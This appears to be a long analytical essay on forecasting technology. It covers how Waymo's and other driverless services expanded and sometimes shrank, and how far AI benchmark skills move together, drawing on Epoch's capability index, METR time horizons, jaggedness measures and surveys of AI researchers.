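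Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones* (2025) reported that Waymo was providing 250,000 trips a week in June 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. That gives a doubling time of T = 12 · ln 2 / ln 5, or about 5 months. Other measures and dates give very different doubling times.

| Measure | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rides, all cities | 50,000 in June 2024 | 250,000 in June 2025 | 5 months |
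| Weekly rides, all cities | 250,000 in June 2025 | 500,000 in May 2026 | 11 months |
| Area in California | 250 square miles in June 2025 | 500 in September 2026 | 15 months |
| Area in Phoenix | 180 square miles in May 2023 | 350 in September 2026 | 42 months |
| Monthly rides in California | 1.02 million in September 2025 | 1.53 million in September 2026 | 21 months |
| Weekly rides in California | 330,400 in April 2026 | 357,000 in September 2026 | 45 months |
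| Quarterly miles in California | 28.2 million in spring 2026 | 33.3 million in summer 2026 | 13 months |
| Quarterly rides in California | 4.21 million in spring 2026 | 4.08 million in summer 2026 | None, since rides fell |

The May 2026 figure comes from a company statement, quoted by WDBO, that Waymo was providing "over half a million" trips a week. Most of the California figures come from state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, or follow from the percentage changes given there.

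A forecaster who had extended the five-month doubling from June 2025 would have expected about 1.1 million weekly rides by May 2026, roughly twice the number Waymo reported. Growth in a new market is often fastest at the start, when the base is small, so early growth rates are the worst ones to extrapolate. The last two rows cover the same cars in the same state over the same three months, yet miles rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%. The difference came from driving without a rider, which rose from 41.1% of all miles in the previous quarter to 47.9%.

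Forecasters also can't safely fill in missing numbers. Herger estimates 4 million rides a month across the country by scaling up a figure of 1.4 million for the Bay Area. But all of California had only about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, or roughly 1.25 million a month, according to state data. In September, the state had 1.53 million rides and about 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars, which would imply about 2.8 million rides nationally if cars elsewhere were equally busy. That is probably still too high, since cars in newer cities may be less busy.

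### Where the domain shrank

In 2026 Waymo twice removed driving conditions it had already opened to the public from its operational domain, both times after its cars had failed in conditions it had approved.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo detected what might have been deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo narrowed its cars' "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where fast roads might flood. Waymo later filed the change as a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns all of them, it can shrink the whole fleet's domain within a day, without bringing any cars into a garage.

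The new limits weren't tight enough to keep another empty car from getting stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May. According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio was already closed. An outsider looking at the maps in early May would have overestimated the operational domain, and Waymo seems to have overestimated it too.

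The other failure was on freeways, where six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions, but on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to the cars sometimes not recognising the construction zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city, as Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) reported on 21 May.

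New software began reaching Waymo's cars on 16 June, and some of them were back on freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the public could not take freeways again until 29 July, and then only in Phoenix and only if they joined another interest list.

Waymo's public freeway rides were unavailable for 69 days of roughly their first nine months. A forecast that Waymo would offer them *by* June 2026 came true, but a forecast that it would offer them *on* 30 June was wrong. Because a domain can shrink, forecasts need to distinguish between offering a service by a date and offering it on that date.

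The pause probably reduced Waymo's ridership too. In Hubbard's data, weekly rides in California were 9% lower in July and August than in June, then reached a record in September after freeways began to reopen. The timing fits, but Waymo was also adding cars and territory, and demand might have fallen over the summer anyway.

Some recalls do not reduce where a driverless service operates. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software update that the affected vehicles had already received. That fault concerned how well the cars drove, so a count of all recalls would mix it with the two that changed where the cars could go.

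Cruise's driverless service shrank the most. After a crash involving a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, and within days the company stopped driverless service everywhere else. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, decided not to bring the service back and ended its funding, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. A forecaster who considered only the technology would have missed at least two of these three decisions.

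### What carried over and what Waymo had to redo

Waymo (2025) wrote that its system could now "navigate new cities safely and faster", and cited its expansion from Phoenix as proof. The opening dates support "faster". The best public evidence for "safely" comes from Atlanta, where Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same area. In 5.4 million driverless miles there, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 86% fewer that injured someone. Across the five areas Waymo analysed, both reductions were 82%. The cars therefore did no worse in Atlanta, which has its own layout and traffic, than in the cities where Waymo had learned to drive.

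These are the company's own figures, and they can't yet show much about the worst crashes. Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, and its cars had none. But even if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of none would be e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The airbag and injury figures are much stronger evidence, because those crashes happen often enough to compare rates.

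Waymo uses essentially the same software everywhere, so a weakness found in one city is likely to be present in the others too. It restricted cars across the country after a problem on a single flooded road, and suspended freeway rides in Los Angeles after mistakes in Phoenix and the Bay Area. A forecaster should therefore not treat 15 cities as 15 independent chances of success, because their services will tend to open faster together and close together.

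Waymo has to repeat other work in each place. Electrek's *Waymo expands CA service area by ~50% just before Tesla robotaxi launch* (2025) describes Waymo testing and mapping new roads before it offers service on them. Waymo had to run separate freeway and airport tests in Dallas, although it had already opened service on freeways and at airports elsewhere. In cold cities, it also has to work out how to keep the cars clean and charged. For London and Munich, it has arranged insurance and claims handling with a European partner.

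New vehicles also mean repeating some of the work. Washenko (2026) reports in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that in August 2026 everyone in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could ride in Waymo's new van. But the freeway recall covered only cars with the previous, fifth-generation system, because no others in the fleet could yet drive on freeways without a human driver. The operational domain could therefore depend on which vehicle arrived. According to Herger, most of the first fleet in Las Vegas were the new vans.

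### What sets the boundary

SAE accepts that business considerations can limit an operational design domain (ODD), so the edge of a service map might reflect the driving system's abilities, the law, a shortage of cars or a lack of customers. The order of events sometimes helps identify the reason. For example, if rides begin as soon as regulators grant a permit, the lack of a permit probably delayed them.

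By that test, the law did not delay freeway rides in California. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the state's utilities commission approved them in March 2024, 20 months before the public could take them. Waymo carried its own employees for most of that time. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

Legal approval may have determined when Waymo could open in San Diego. California requires approval from two agencies. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the utilities commission gave its approval on 14 August 2026, after the motor vehicle department had approved the same areas the year before. Public rides began 18 days later. But Tampa and Denver opened on the same day as San Diego, and neither needed California's permission. Waymo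 may have held those two back to launch all three together, or none of them may have been ready sooner. London is a clearer example of a legal limit. Waymo planned to start commercial rides there in September 2026, but Popa reported that it still had no permit by the middle of the month.

Legal permission also covers a much larger area than the service does. After the August decision, the number of census tracts in Waymo's report to the state rose from 1,796 to 6,298, while rides over the quarter fell slightly. Someone who used permits to measure the deployed domain would have seen it more than triple that summer. Waymo had said it would not launch in all of the approved areas immediately, and its October expansion did not include Sacramento, for example, which was one of them.

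The supply of cars probably explains part of the pattern. Los Angeles had five times as many cars per square mile as Phoenix, and Waymo could have spread them over a larger zone if it had accepted longer waits. In the newest cities, a few dozen cars could hardly serve a zone as large as Phoenix's. But a shortage doesn't explain California well in the summer of 2026, when cars drove nearly half their miles empty. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons, which the data can't distinguish: the fleet may have outgrown demand, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new territory, or the freeway pause may have left cars badly distributed.

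Driverless cars need remote assistance wherever they operate. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or about 4 times for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grows roughly in line with mileage. At that rate, the 4 million miles a week that Waymo drives nationally would produce about 2,800 stops a day. A company could staff for that number if the stops were spread evenly, but they can surge, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. Remote help seems to limit how well the service handles disruptions more than where and in what conditions it can operate, though it can also help restore service in conditions where it was suspended. Part of the remedy for the freeway recall was to make more remote help available in construction zones.

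Some limits are commercial and unrelated to how well the cars drive. In Austin and Atlanta, for example, riders could book a Waymo only through Uber's app, according to Waymo's *Where you can go*.

### Other companies' routes

Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began public rides without staff in January 2026. It relies on cameras and doesn't use detailed maps like Waymo's, so adding territory should be cheaper. The size of its zones fits that expectation. Lambert put Tesla's Houston zone at about 250 square miles in October 2026, five times the size of Waymo's there in September. But a large zone can have few taxis. Tesla had only 42 registered in all of Texas in June, though it has since registered many more. Its missed city targets for 2025 also suggest that mapping wasn't the main obstacle to expansion.

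Aurora, which automates long-distance lorries, started with highways, which Waymo left until late. At the end of April 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, mostly on a single interstate. A fixed route between depots avoids most of the pedestrians and awkward kerbs that a taxi meets, although a loaded lorry takes much longer to stop. Aurora's domain grows by routes and hours, so square miles are a poor measure of its growth. Within weeks Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the lorries. Aurora insisted that the person only observed and the system still did all the driving. Neither a regulator nor a crash had forced the change, and the lorry could drive as well as before, but a forecast of "no one in the cab" would have gone from right to wrong.

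Baidu's Apollo Go followed the same sequence in China as Waymo did in America. It won permission for paid rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, then enlarged its zones and added cities. In October 2025, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, the number Waymo had reached four months earlier. A forecaster who followed only American companies would have missed perhaps half of the world's driverless rides, and one whose forecast said "a robotaxi company" without naming a country would have had to decide whether Baidu counted.

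Mercedes-Benz instead sold a Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, to private owners. When it went on sale in Germany in 2022, it worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95, which let drivers use it in moving traffic as well as in jams, but it remained a Level 3 feature. In early 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because it was expensive to build and few customers wanted it. Buyers of the new car could no longer get Level 3, although regulators had not withdrawn their approval and the system had not become worse at driving.

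## Whether AI skills rise together

Waymo's driving system can expand to more cities without gaining the ability to write a letter. But a new chatbot model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and chemistry too. If all AI skills improved together like this, forecasters could track one general measure instead of a long list of domains.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch sorted at least 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

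If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two tests from the same category rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for tests from different categories. A mathematics test would therefore be almost as useful as a second programming test for judging which of two models is better at programming.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Models soon get nearly every question on a benchmark right, and researchers then write harder tests, so few models are ever tested on the same set. A general measure has to account for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch's solution, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

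The method gives each model one number for its ability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. If the slope is 2, a model scores 88% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is one unit below. The slope is steeper when all the questions on a benchmark are about equally hard, which pushes those scores towards 100% and 0%.

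A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known scores. Two models' abilities can be compared even if the models were never scored on the same benchmark, just as two chess players' ratings can be compared even if the players have never met, because they have faced some of the same opponents. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

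On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as an index, which has no maximum and places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also publishes curves that translate an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, so a forecast of the index can be converted into forecasts of benchmark scores.

The main attraction for forecasters is a trend that outlasts any single test. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also drew a straight line through the best models up to September 2024, which predicted later progress well for such a simple forecast. It was only slightly too low, even though the following year brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

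### How well the index predicts

Ho and colleagues checked the index against benchmark scores using R², the share of variation in the scores that its predictions explain. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But they had used the same scores to estimate the abilities and difficulties, so these figures measure fit rather than forecasting accuracy. The fit has about 250 adjustable numbers for 1,324 scores, too few to reproduce every score exactly. A forecaster would still want to test the index on scores left out of the fit.

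Their comparison with time horizons comes closer to that. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures horizons mainly on software tasks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon, then checked it on the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85, and the formula was

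horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5 this gives about 181 minutes, while METR measured about 137.

Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less well than the mixture of tests did. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easier to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though the horizons are also based on software tasks. This is the best evidence for a general measure, since the mixture predicted performance in one domain better than a test from that domain did.

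The index is less useful for telling the best models apart. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. In their formula, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.2), or about 2.1, so an error that small in a model's estimated ability could double or halve its predicted horizon.

### The second dimension

Another way to test for a general capability factor is principal component analysis. Suppose a school plots each pupil as a point, with the mathematics mark along one axis and the French mark along the other. If pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in French, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, which here corresponds roughly to the sum of the two marks. Then it finds the longest direction at right angles to the first, which corresponds roughly to the difference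 between the marks. The same procedure works for AI models scored on dozens of benchmarks, where the cloud has dozens of dimensions.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the direction along which models' scores varied most accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it works much like an average of the scores. Epoch then ran the same analysis on a same-sized table of random numbers. The second direction in the real data explained only slightly more variance than chance would produce, and the others looked like noise.

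Models scored high on the second dimension if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but poor at video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named the dimension "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their index. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

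The index cannot reproduce such reversals because its formula gives a model with more ability a higher expected score on every benchmark. Explaining half the variance is also less useful than it sounds for forecasting a single test, because the other half includes real strengths as well as noise. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores before the analysis, using the five most similar models for each gap, which may have made models look more alike than they are.

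Statisticians can instead assume that each model has several abilities and that each benchmark depends on them in different proportions. This requires more data, because when most models have scores on only a few benchmarks, very different sets of abilities can fit those scores equally well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied a version of this approach to results from a public leaderboard. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. This alternative predicted results on held-out tasks better than an existing method that extracts abilities by principal component analysis.

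A factor that partly measures size can still be useful for forecasting if companies keep making general models larger or otherwise better across the board. It is a poor guide to a small model trained for one job. Epoch accepts that a specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its domain.

### Why skills might move together

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general dimension, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but companies work on many skills at once because customers want them all.

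The two explanations lead to different forecasts for tasks that nobody has benchmarked. In a deep world, a rising index is good evidence that models are also getting better at tasks like planning a nurse's shift, but in a contingent world, they improve at such a task only if a company collects training data for it. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that no company has trained them for, though outsiders can't easily tell which tasks qualify.

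The recent speed-up in AI progress raises the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that growth in ability nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in separate measures and found it in three that concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) because computers can check the answers. Progress had not visibly accelerated on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though Epoch had too little earlier data to be sure. An index could therefore rise faster because of a few skills that companies are training hard.

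The correlations themselves also depend on which models Epoch compares. Imagine that a model's score on any test is the sum of general progress, which all tests share, and a particular strength on that test. The correlation between two tests is then

variance of general progress / (variance of general progress + variance of particular strengths).

Among models released over several years, general progress might have a variance of 9 and particular strengths a variance of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models released in one season, general progress might have a variance of 0.25. The correlation then falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the variance of particular strengths is still 1.

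Epoch AI similarly warns that models separated by years differ on almost any task. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, two models that nearly any test would rank in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common. With so few, the rank correlation between two unrelated tests varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, though a median over many pairs is steadier. The general measure is therefore more trustworthy for comparing AI in 2020 with AI in 2026 than for choosing between two models from the same month.

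### One trend at very different levels

Even a perfect correlation between two skills would not show how far one lags behind the other. If models always reached a given standard in programming two years before they reached it in using a web browser, they would rank in the same order on both skills, but a company that needed the browser work would still have to wait two more years.

METR has tried to measure such gaps. Its usual method is to time skilled people on each task, let a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve:

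chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so a task must be about five times shorter than the horizon for an 80% chance of success and about 200 times shorter for a 99% chance. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance on tasks of about 24 minutes and a 99% chance on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on choices of method.

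METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. If a benchmark gave results for separate tasks or difficulty bands, METR estimated both h and β. If it gave only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that produced that score.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025, at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
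| Using a computer's screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | From separate data | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | None, since length hardly predicts difficulty | None |

In every domain where METR could measure a horizon, it grew exponentially or faster, which favours the general view. But computer use was far behind. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, which is about the gap METR reports. A fairly small weakness, inaccurate mouse clicking, may have caused much of this gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found that more than 75% of the failures it sampled involved inaccurate clicks. If so, better clicking could close the gap suddenly, although models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a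 page directly.

Growth rates can differ too, as they do between software and driving. Over 20 months, a software horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while a driving horizon that doubles every 20 months only doubles. The ratio between them grows 16-fold, even though both rise steadily and their rank correlation over time is 1. Someone who used software progress to forecast driving would correctly predict that driving improves but be badly wrong about when it reaches a given level.

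The Tesla figures come from drivers who report how far they travel before having to take over. METR treated an hour without a takeover as success at a one-hour task. If takeovers occur at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of getting through t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), so the 50% time horizon is about 0.69k minutes. A taxi's chance of finishing a trip unaided would need to be much higher than 50%. Drivers may mostly use the software where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the horizon. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

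The other data have weaknesses too. For one mathematics benchmark, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked through sample problems alone, got 24 of 28 right, and used those solving times to estimate how long people take. For programming contests, Kwa relied on memories of practising for job interviews and assumed median times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. Some leaderboards omitted the best models, and some estimated horizons were longer than the longest task in the benchmark. These problems could easily change one domain's horizon by a large factor, but they are less likely to explain a hundredfold gap.

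METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where AI is about to improve, so fields where AI improves slowly may be missing from the benchmarks. Management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

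### Software horizons in late 2026

Between 2019 and 2025, METR's main software horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) got the same long-run figure, 196 days, when it re-estimated the newer models on a larger set of tasks. But METR was running out of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. It also puts the horizon of the best model of March 2025 at 59 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from early 2026, Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

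METR has since added harder tasks, which would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The article also says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and it gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. That is eightfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

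A horizon counts a person's working time, and the model may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that person to a new contractor rather than an employee who knows the code. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So abilities are uneven even within software.

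The new tests also include work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

Everyday work inside AI companies may be further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But a forecaster can't just move the curve back by 20 months, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.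 The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison converts an index into a horizon and uses the companies' own estimates. Even if Naam's figure for OpenAI were three times too high, the inferred horizon would still be 11 times as long as OpenAI's.

### A number for unevenness

A general average could be more informative if it came with a measure of jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one. (Morris was also the first author of *Levels of AGI*.) For each task, the group at Google DeepMind calculates how far a model is above or below people:

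z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which are limited to between −3 and 3 so that one superhuman skill cannot dominate the result. A model that is equally far below people at everything has a J of 0, so a model can have a low J and still perform poorly.

Their worked example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its z-score was −1.02.

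| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better on both tasks, and its J is lower because it improved more on the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

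Morris, Altman and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and a third task could reverse the result. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories. If both Gemini models were equally bad at that, each with a z of −3, J would rise to 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer model would be the more jagged.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score on AIME gives a z of only 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29. It could improve its mathematics score only slightly but its puzzle score by a lot, so further progress would tend to make its skills look more even. A different pair of tasks might have shown the gap growing. To track jaggedness over time, forecasters would need a broad list of tasks, fixed in advance, on which scores still have enough room to rise.

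### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Average scores can also hide how much a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI wants its index to capture the best a model can do, so it uses the model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, such as how long the model may think, but a business may care more about how the model does on its worst attempts.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured that lower end with 544 questions that most people find easy. One is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, which might differ in a name or the layout of an image. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row,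 which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by more than 29 points on consistency. Refusals account for 4.4 points of its shortfall.

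If mistakes occurred at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time because it tends to fail the same few questions. Repeated failures are easier to manage, since an operator who finds such a question can send it to a person. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

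Some of the results support a general measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four broad categories of question. The order of lower-ranked models varied more between categories. GPT-6 Luna was consistent on 52% of the reasoning and language families, compared with 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but on mathematical and rule-following questions Flash-Lite scored 47% and Luna 30%.

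Different tasks were also hard for people and for models. Among the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and on reasoning and language, and best on vision. Models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, and visual mistakes made up 73% of their wrong answers. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. A single scale of difficulty couldn't describe both, so a forecaster can't assume that an AI that passes a hard exam can do the tasks people find easy.

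Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. They also didn't measure how consistent people are. Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, with one attempt each, and the best models did better on a single try. A tired person might well get a question wrong at least once in 16 attempts.

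*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence (2026)* argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable. The question variants in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest how hard that can be to tell. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four variants, they were usually confined to one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers. Even "simple spatial questions" would therefore be too broad a domain for a forecast.

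## Forecasts of named AI tasks and how they turned out

Surveys of AI researchers are closer to an experiment on wording than the driving record is. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues have asked AI researchers about both broad thresholds and named tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes their first survey, conducted in 2016 with 352 participants, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The team ran the survey again in 2022 and in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted.

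### All tasks or all occupations

Some participants forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

Each person gave three years and a probability for each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the years in which the average reached 10% and 50%.

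| Survey | Every task: 10% and 50% | Every occupation: 10% and 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 and 2061 | 2036 and 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 and 2060 | 2050 and 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 and 2047 | 2037 and 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys it was at least 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no participant necessarily contradicted themselves. The researchers assigned people to the questions at random, so one group is unlikely to have just happened to be more pessimistic.

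Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People forecasting occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. (They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to the fields where AI has since improved fastest.) They may also have assumed that occupations involve physical work, or that employers would have to adopt the machines.

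Some evidence suggests that readers make the last of these mistakes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question had told participants that capability alone was enough. The researchers who took the survey could also have missed that instruction, since the median time spent on the whole survey was about 16 minutes.

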